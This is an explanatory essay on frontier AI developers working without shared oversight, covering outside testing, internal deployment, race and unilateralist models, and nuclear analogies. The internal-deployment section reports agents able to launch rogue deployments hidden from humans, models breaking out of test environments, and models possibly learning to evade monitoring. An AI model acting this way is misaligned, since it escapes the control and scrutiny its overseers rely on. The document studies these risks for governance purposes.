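# Separate AI developers without shared oversight, and the safeguards proposed

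## Who builds the most powerful AI systems and who oversees them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models built so far. Training one takes more computing power, money and specialist staff than most organisations can gather, so a small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, do most of it. They compete for the same customers and keep much of what they learn to themselves, and no single authority can investigate all of them.

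Separate development means that AI developers do not routinely tell each other, or any common overseer, what they are building and what has gone wrong. Shared oversight means that several developers are open to inspection and held to the same requirements under a common body or rule. In late 2026, separate development is the norm, and the oversight that exists is patchy and mostly depends on a developer's consent.

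### The developers

OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. These three companies lead most comparisons, but their order depends on the measure and changes within weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 58 in late October, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50. A month later, Google's models held the top three places on Arena's general leaderboard, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. Arena is a website where people vote between models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, so it measures what people like, which is only loosely related to what a model can do. Between the two rankings, all three companies released new flagship models within ten days of each other, according to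 the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Several other American companies are close behind. Meta's Muse Wonder tied for third place on Arena's November board. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI makes Grok, and Thinking Machines makes the Inkling models. Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. The forum's other members are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

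The main Chinese developers are Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM), Tencent and Xiaomi. Many of their models have open weights, meaning the company publishes the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download and run it. Chinese models appear to trail the leaders by much more on Artificial Analysis's tests than on Arena. On the Artificial Analysis tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published, scored 46, 12 points behind the leader. The best models with published weights, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, scored 32. On Arena's ranking for web-interface coding, Alibaba's closed-weight Qwen4-Max came ninth, one place ahead of a recent OpenAI model. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in France, but none of its models appears in the leading group on either ranking.

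### What outsiders see before a release

OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside testers the most access, but usually only for a short time. OpenAI says it has given testers early checkpoints (saved copies of a model from during its training), some of its own test results, and versions with fewer safeguards. The blogger miclchen collected the dates of such testing in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had two weeks with one OpenAI model in November 2025. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch.

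Some developers now offer outside assessors longer access. OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers, depending on what they need. Anthropic let METR spend eleven weeks on its internal research data. However, Anthropic was not required to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release and decided not to. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, describes this decision as a first for a major model.

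The best evidence that Google and Meta have given outsiders access is a pilot that METR ran with them, Anthropic and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company showed METR its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. The terms were generous to the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and that METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant".

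SpaceXAI is harder for outsiders to assess. The company, formerly called xAI, has given METR access to models, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation of a Grok model. The same list has three entries for DeepSeek and Qwen models, all marked as done without company involvement. Open weights make this kind of outside evaluation much easier because anyone can examine the model's internals, which users of Claude or GPT cannot do. However, outsiders can't begin that work until the weights are released.

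Governments mostly see what developers choose to show them. In the United States, oversight falls to CAISSI, a small division of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its findings, according to an Associated Press story in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the administration had still not published it. In the European Union, where Mistral is based, the code of practice for general-purpose models calls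 for a detailed report once a developer places one of the most capable models on the market.

### Between companies, inside them, and between states

The most familiar kind of separation is between companies, and it is hard to undo because companies withhold information that could help their rivals. In November, before METR published its finished study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the choice in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up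 would help rivals go faster and so make the risk worse.

That argument has some force. The redacted material was hazard information (knowledge of how systems fail or can be misused), in the sense that METR's judgement of the risk rested on it. It was also capability information (knowledge of how advanced a rival's systems are). A company that withholds such a document to protect capability information withholds the hazard information too. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's models, which may partly address this problem, though it would cover only commercially available models.

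People inside one company can also be cut off from each other. A research group may put a new model to work on the training code while the safety staff and the board know of it only from summaries. There is little public evidence of this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It proposes a list of what developers should record about the models they use in-house, and says such disclosure would reassure board members and safety teams as well as governments and the public. It is reasonable to infer that those insiders do not always have that assurance now.

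The clearest case between states involves two allies, Britain and the United States. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which summarises a Telegraph story of 11 October, reports that the administration has since reversed that decision. While the request stood, any developer that complied would have withheld its model from a testing body with several times the budget of its American counterpart. Chinese developers answer to the Chinese government, and no testing body sees both American and Chinese models before release.

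### Internal deployment

Testing before release assumes that release is when the risk begins. A company can put a model to work on its own premises months earlier, or never release it at all. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment: the system is running and doing useful work, but only within the organisation that made it. (Charnock and colleagues draw the line differently. They count any model that does privileged work such as AI research or training-data generation, even if the public can use it too, because the risk comes from the work.)

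An in-house model often has fewer restrictions and more access than the public version. Developers commonly use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. Staff may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions. Kwon and Casper note that an internal research system might read the company's code, write to parts of it, launch training runs and use other AI systems, while a public chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers.

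A model can do harm before any outsider has tested it. In its spring pilot, METR examined whether the AI agents then in use at four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. By September, all four companies had confirmed that models had broken out of test environments.

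A model can also help to build its successor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes METR's autumn study, which found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Much of the work came from three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Human researchers remained in control. Staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure calls for caution, because in May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because people's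 answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. The internal models rule that out, so the public record alone would have misled an observer.

METR (2026), in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a reason to doubt that a better test before release would fix this. If the next model misbehaves much less, its training may have made it safer or taught it to escape the monitoring, and a tester who sees only the finished model cannot tell which. Finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. US nuclear regulators have that sort of access, with inspectors on site and live monitoring data. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE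 Act, cover internal use, but through periodic summaries that, as Kwon and Casper read the laws, nobody independently verifies.

### Visibility, coordination, accountability

Shared oversight supplies three things that separation removes, and a safeguard can be judged by how much of each it restores.

Visibility means that someone outside the developer knows what is being built and what has gone wrong. It matters who knows. In November, METR's researchers saw the evidence from Anthropic, while other developers, most officials and the public saw a version without the key parts. It also matters when outsiders find out, because a model can be at work for a long time before its release.

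Coordination lets groups act together, so that none has to make a sacrifice alone. Suppose two companies would each delay a risky model if the other did. Unless they can agree to delay and verify that the other is complying, each has a reason to go ahead. Public statements do not solve this problem. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Their endorsements were not binding, and the ten days of flagship releases followed two months later, though those releases do not prove that nobody slowed down.

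Accountability means that someone can require a change and penalise a failure. Outside reviewers can have visibility into a developer's work without being able to hold it accountable, as METR's position at Anthropic shows. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR could publish that disagreement but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

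A state can act against a developer, at least after the fact. California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general calls a loss of control. The White House accord that six companies signed in September relies on the companies' promises. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and said they "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance capacity, lists approval requirements, arrangements for suspending or withdrawing a system, and records of actual intervention as separate items. This distinction helps in judging any such arrangement, because an authority may have the first two and never have used them.

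The table sets out the main proposals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress has several bills on frontier AI before it, including the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor was reworking in November. The table's entries describe the position without these bills.

| Safeguard | Who acts | Voluntary or required | Test it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
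| Sharing hazard information | Developers, directly or through an industry body | Voluntary | Visibility, coordination |
| Reporting incidents | Developers, to a public authority | Required under EU rules and California law, and under New York law from January 2027 | Visibility, accountability |
| Outside evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers | Independent organisations; employees | Access mostly voluntary; some legal protection for whistleblowers | Visibility |
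| Industry standards body | Developers jointly, with or without government backing | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts the standard | Coordination, accountability |
| Licensing | A government authority | Required wherever a legislature adopts it | Accountability, visibility |
| Agreements between states | Governments | States choose whether to join | Coordination |
| Merging projects | Developers or governments | Either | Coordination, visibility |

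## Working out when separate development adds risk

Separate development adds risk only under certain conditions. In many industries, rival firms keep secrets from each other, and in most of those industries this doesn't harm the public. In AI, people worry about it for three main reasons. Developers might skimp on precautions in order to finish first. The most optimistic of several developers might take a step that the others think unwise. And what one developer learns from a failure might never reach the others. These worries rest on different assumptions, so a safeguard that deals with one can fail to address the others.

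### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of an AI race that researchers still use as a starting point. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

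A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader chooses safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up. The runner-up therefore prefers to lose as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

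The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e, or zero if the lead is larger than the enmity. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60%, and if enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe without losing.

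The average risk depends on how capable the teams are assumed to be. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the gap between the best and second best of n teams averages 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, the average chance of disaster is then 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1), which is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. These numbers are not forecasts. They are so high because, on this scale, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as one that goes from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

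Armstrong and colleagues also solved two cases in which teams know less. In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team that knows it is strong can afford to be careful, so the danger comes from weak teams that happen to win. In the no-information case, teams don't know even their own capability, and they all choose the same safety level. Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

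With capabilities between 0 and 1 and e = 1, average risk is the same whether information is private or public. With no information, the risk for n teams is (n − 1)/n, or 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The differences between the cases are clearer in other settings. The table gives the chance of disaster according to the paper's formulas, where µ is the highest capability a team can have. The larger µ is, the more skill matters in the race relative to cutting corners.

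| Teams | µ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk is lowest under ignorance in every row of the table. Public information can be riskier or safer than private information, depending on how hostile the teams are and how much skill matters. Five teams are riskier than two throughout the table, but not in every case. If µ = 5 and e = 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

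The model applies to a real situation to the extent that coming first is worth much more than coming second, precautions cause delays that matter, and a rival is close behind. Someone judging a particular case could start by asking what a developer would lose by releasing an AI model three months late. If it would lose a few customers, the pressure to skimp on precautions is mild. If its managers believe, rightly or wrongly, that the first company to reach some level of capability will stay ahead for good, the pressure is severe.

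### Whether more rivals make a race more dangerous

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied the number of competitors more closely. Their model is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

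They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only up to a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago news article about the paper, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why company heads warn about AI and call for regulation while spending billions to build it. A rule that binds every firm would relieve the pressure on each to keep up.

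The critical size matters for policy because the effect of resources changes direction there. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but according to the article, it may also make AGI safer when there are few firms, since they can then work on safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms. The paper finds that merging firms can help in some conditions, and so can a cautious public project. A firm can also help by committing to go slower, if its rivals believe it, because they then have less reason to hurry. September's non-binding endorsements of a slowdown are a weak example of such a commitment.

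Polborn, one of the three authors, had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). He found that two competitors are the worst case and that further competitors make everyone less reckless. In his model, every firm ends up with a product, and the least restrained product determines whether a catastrophe happens. Loosening a product's restraints makes it stronger and so more likely to win, but a small loosening raises a firm's chance of winning by less when there are more competitors. That increase is proportional to (N − 1)/N² for N firms, which is 0.25 for two firms, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten.

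Polborn's result holds only if firms care much less about the prize than about the catastrophe. Under his equilibrium condition, two firms are more reckless than three only when they would gain less from winning than they would lose in a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also assume that firms share a fixed pool of resources, so each additional firm leaves less for the others, whereas in Polborn's model a firm that shows restraint gives up only competitive strength.

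Reducing the number of developers from two to one removes the race in all of these models. Going from five to two reduces the risk according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but could increase it according to Polborn. In Polborn's model, all firms choose the same level of restraint in equilibrium, and the firm that most wants to win determines what that level can be. If that firm stays out of an agreement on voluntary standards, the others have a reason to loosen their own restraints.

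### The unilateralist's curse

A race requires developers who want to win, but another problem arises even if every developer cares only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call it the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several groups can take a step alone, the step happens more often than it would if the groups pooled their judgement.

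Suppose five developers each have a model that could help people make dangerous pathogens, and each is considering publishing its model's weights. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each developer, despite judging carefully, has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.95^5, or about 77%. That leaves a 23% chance that at least one publishes, compared with 5% if there were only one developer. With ten developers, the chance rises to 40%. In general, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each developer's chance of error and N is the number of developers.

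Bostrom and colleagues use a slightly more detailed version, in which each group estimates the value of a step and the errors follow a bell curve. If the step's harm equals the typical size of an error, each group has about a 16% chance of thinking the step beneficial. With four groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

Independence is a strong assumption for AI developers, who hire from the same universities, read the same papers and use many of the same tests. If all five always made the same mistakes, they would act like one group, and the chance of publication would stay at 5%. Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 2% chance that every group makes the same mistake, and the rest of each group's 5% chance of a mistake is independent. The chance that somebody publishes is then 16% with five groups and 28% with ten.

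However, correlated errors also make the groups worse at correcting each other, so a committee of developers who all trust the same flawed test is much less useful than it appears. If five groups with independent errors took a majority vote, they would wrongly approve publication only about once in 900 cases. With the 2% shared mistake, they would do so about once in 50.

The curse applies when one group's action is enough, others cannot easily undo it, and the groups decide separately. Publishing weights meets all three conditions, because nobody can recall the copies. Offering a model through a website fits less well, since the company can withdraw it. The formula assumes that the groups share a goal. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay on an internet forum, points out that the argument fails if groups act from private interests or have different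 values. A company that publishes a model to hurt a rival's business hasn't misjudged the common good, so hearing other people's estimates will not change its decision.

Groups can reduce this risk by sharing their data and reasoning before they decide, though Bostrom and colleagues note that well-informed people often still disagree. A group can also adjust its judgement on its own. If it finds that it is the only one in favour, it should suspect that it has overestimated the benefit, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below their own estimate. In one example in the paper, a single group should act whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but each of two groups should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four groups for at least 1.

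Groups can also hand the decision to a vote or an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, until they had agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar the following February. National law works less well against a worldwide hazard, because the country with the most favorable view of a project will allow it. Agreements that need unanimity create the opposite bias, because if any one group can block a step, groups will block too many good ones.

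The main objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with his security clearance presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that some unilateral action might have been useful in the past because people were too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds other examples, including Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that deference already holds back progress in most fields and that advocates of caution should point to specific harms.

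*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) suggests judging the risk of acting alone by whether society has later checks that would catch a mistake. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the problem. Caution matters more where such checks are missing, and Armstrong gives three kinds of case: rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He thought future AI would belong to all three. Ten years later, AI is more regulated, but a model still has to pass few outside checks before its developer deploys it.

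### Lessons that stay inside one company

Separate developers can also each have to discover the same danger for themselves. In a hypothetical case, five laboratories train similar AI agents, and one kind of failure happens on average once in every 1,000 runs. If each laboratory has done 200 runs, the chance that a given laboratory has seen the failure at least once is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%. If the five pooled their records, the chance that their combined 1,000 runs included the failure would be 63%.

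Through the pool, all five laboratories learn of a failure that any one of them has seen. The chance that at least one has seen it is 63% whether or not they share anything. If they share the first case at once and all of them fix the problem, there will be only one accident, rather than the five that would eventually occur if each laboratory fixed the problem only after seeing it for itself.

Pooling helps even more when a single case is not enough to recognise a pattern. Staff might dismiss one odd run as a fluke and investigate only after a second. A laboratory with 200 runs has a 1.7% chance of having seen the failure at least twice, and the chance that at least one of the five laboratories has is 8%. The chance rises to 26% when they pool their runs, so the laboratories together can hold evidence of a problem that none of them has noticed.

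The example assumes that the systems fail in similar ways. If only two of the other four laboratories use comparable agents, the useful pool is 600 runs and the chance falls to 45%. The laboratories must also notice the failure, record it honestly and describe it well enough for others to use. A database of vague incident reports would be of little use, however many runs it covered. Pooling helps most with rare failures that do limited damage at first. It adds little for common failures, which every developer soon meets on its own, or for a failure so severe that the first case is a catastrophe.

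### Why some information raises the risk

The effect of information on risk depends on what developers learn. Pooling records reduces risk because the laboratories learn about hazards, which helps a developer avoid an accident whether it is ahead or behind. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn about capabilities, and are safer the less they know, because a team may learn that a small cut in precautions would win the race.

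Even information about hazards can lose some of its value in a race. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider this, but the effect can be calculated from their payoffs. Suppose a shared lesson halves the chance of disaster at every level of precaution, and two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1 know each other's capability. At an enmity of 1, the average risk falls by half, from 67% to 33%. At an enmity of 0.5, it falls only from 42% to 33%, because the lesson makes cutting precautions less risky for the runner-up, and the leader must then cut its own to stay ahead. At that same enmity, if the lead is 0.4, the risk rises from 20% to 30%.

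That is a reason to combine information sharing with a minimum standard for every developer, so that they can't use the whole benefit to go faster. The possibility that developers will speed up is only a weak reason to withhold the lesson, since the average risk still falls in both examples.

The claim that capability information is dangerous also needs qualifying. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a race between two states in which a higher score raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. A parameter, m, measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 6, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one that leads by 0.5 wins about 95%.

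Revealing capabilities then makes states compete less if they are far apart, because the one behind has little hope of catching up, but makes them cut precautions sharply if they are close together. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are decisive enough for the second effect to outweigh the first. In the example they plot, with capabilities from 0 to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the change comes at m = 6. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private information.

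Their historical examples show both effects. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that build-up. By contrast, the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the two countries were close, and President Eisenhower put more weight on speed. The authors chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they are not a test of it.

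Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is closer to AI, where a developer that never takes the lead can still have a serious accident. When the loser's precautions matter too, both sides take fewer, because each side's caution slows it down just as much but only partly determines overall safety. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own capability, each side's safety level falls by up to 45%.

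In late 2026, public test scores show the two leading AI developers almost level. In the race models, public information about such a close contest is dangerous if small leads are decisive. So far small leads don't seem to be decisive, since the order changes within weeks and the companies that fall behind still find customers.

The two kinds of information often come in the same document, as they did in METR's study of Anthropic, so a safeguard needs a way to separate them. One test is to ask what a competitor would do differently after reading a report. If the competitor would fix a fault, the report should circulate widely. If the competitor would change its release date or copy a method, perhaps only an evaluator or an authority should see the report. Somebody has to receive some capability information, because nobody can check a promise to slow down without knowing how fast a developer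 is moving.

### What happens when people play the race

The models assume that players calculate perfectly. Games and experiments put actual people in similar positions. The longest-running example is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the next decade or so of AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games, lasting almost 200 hours in total, between September 2020 and July 2024.

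Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions, such as a treaty or a spying operation, and divided its research effort among possible advances. All teams committed to their moves before learning what the others had done, and they could keep some moves secret. If a team reached the most advanced level of AI, a dice roll usually decided whether that AI was safe.

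The facilitators report that the companies almost always raced each other when all research was public. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in their own research. Several teams frequently reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, each with its own dice roll, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. Good endings almost always required coordination, but agreements were hard to keep. Microsoft's players, for example, signed a treaty to stop advancing AI until the safety research was complete, then carried on in secret.

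These findings are suggestive at best. The three facilitators who gave the evidence also designed the game and helped write the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper does not report how often each outcome occurred. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI or were training to, and the conference games took place at events for a community already worried about AI risk. The designers also made companies race ahead of governments unless the governments took early action, so the games are better evidence of how agreements fail than of how likely a race is.

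*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of players chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player 1 step forward, while Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but carried more risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and could then end after any round, so players could not plan for the finish. After five rounds, a player who always chose Unsafe would be 2.5 steps ahead of one who always chose Safe.

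The researchers conclude that a taste for risk does not by itself explain the unsafe choices. Players tended to continue as they had begun, responded to what their opponent did, and feared falling behind. If developers behave the same way, then early conduct is important, and a trustworthy signal that a rival is being careful could do more good than appealing to each company's conscience. But players in the experiment bore the risks they took, so it tests how people respond to competition, not how they would behave if their choices also endangered others.

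### When competition makes AI safer

There is a reasonable case that separate, competing developers make AI safer. Customers do not want a coding assistant that deletes their files or a chatbot that reveals their data, and they can switch to a rival with fewer such faults. Competitors also have a motive to find and publicise each other's mistakes. If developers use different methods, one hidden flaw is less likely to affect every system. In terms of the unilateralist's curse, variety makes errors less correlated, so a second opinion is more useful. Armstrong makes the related point that the rules of markets, courts and science can put individual participants' biases to good use.

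This argument is strongest for harms that buyers suffer themselves and notice quickly. It is weaker when the harm falls on strangers, such as when a model helps someone make a pathogen, because the buyer loses nothing by choosing a slightly faster model. It is weaker still for faults that stay hidden inside the company, since customers cannot avoid a model that the developer uses only for its own research.

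In all the race models, a developer that takes more precautions becomes a weaker competitor, so being safer never helps a product win. In practice, some safety work also makes a model more useful, for instance by making it follow instructions reliably. Most of the race models also have a single finish line, while real developers release one model after another and can learn from their mistakes if those mistakes are small enough to survive. No one has measured enmity or decisiveness for actual companies, and the results can reverse when those values change. Researchers can use the models to identify which conditions to look for, but not to calculate the probability of a disaster.

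The risk added by separate development therefore depends largely on how valuable it is to be first. As long as a company that comes second can catch up and still earn money, AI resembles other competitive industries, and customers have some power to demand safer products. That could change as AI does more of the work of building its successors, a shift that has already begun at Anthropic. If a company with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, a lead of a few months, which used to shrink, might grow.

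## Checking the claim against accidents and incidents

Separation contributes to a failure when somebody knows of a danger, doesn't tell the people exposed to it, and could have prevented harm by telling them. If nobody knew of the danger, there was nothing to share, and if the people who knew could have removed it themselves, the fault lies mainly inside their own organisation. Two nuclear cases from the last century fit the conditions for separation fairly well. The AI incidents of 2026 fit them less well than news coverage suggested.

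### Uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War the US Army ran the atomic bomb project and kept its sites ignorant of each other's work. Physicists at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bomb. Factories at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the form of uranium the bomb needed. Senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb would work, and most of the workers didn't even know about the uranium.

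Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos as a physicist, described the result in a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*. Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium purity wrong, so his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on going there, over the Army's objections. Segrè saw workers wheeling a container of uranium solution through the plant and asked if they would handle purified uranium the same way. They said they would, unaware that it might be dangerous.

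The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required. Since the plant would never hold that much at once, the officers concluded that the plant was safe. They did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction from one atom to the next, and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Feynman said that in a solution, perhaps a hundredth of the amount needed for a bomb could start a reaction, and the radiation could kill people nearby.

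Scientists at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together, and Feynman took the figures to Oak Ridge. An officer there hesitated to let him explain the physics. Feynman argued that the staff couldn't follow the rules reliably without understanding them, and the officer agreed. The engineers then redesigned the plant.

In this case, secrecy kept existing knowledge from the people in danger, and they changed what they did once they were told. But the harm is hypothetical because Segrè noticed the danger in time, and this version depends on a famous storyteller's memory thirty years later. The two sites also had a common overseer, the Army, which could see into both but missed the danger because its officers didn't know enough physics to recognise it.

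Knowing the physics did not make the plant permanently safe either. In June 1958, long after Oak Ridge's engineers had learned about slow neutrons, uranium solution leaked into a drum at the Y-12 plant and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to high doses of radiation.

### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio. The valve should have released some steam to lower the pressure and then closed. Instead, cooling water kept escaping, and emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and concluded that the system had too much water, so they shut the pumps off. After about twenty minutes they realised what was wrong and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only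 9% of full power and suffered no damage.

The same kind of valve stuck open 550 days later, on 28 March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. This time the reactor had been at 97% of full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

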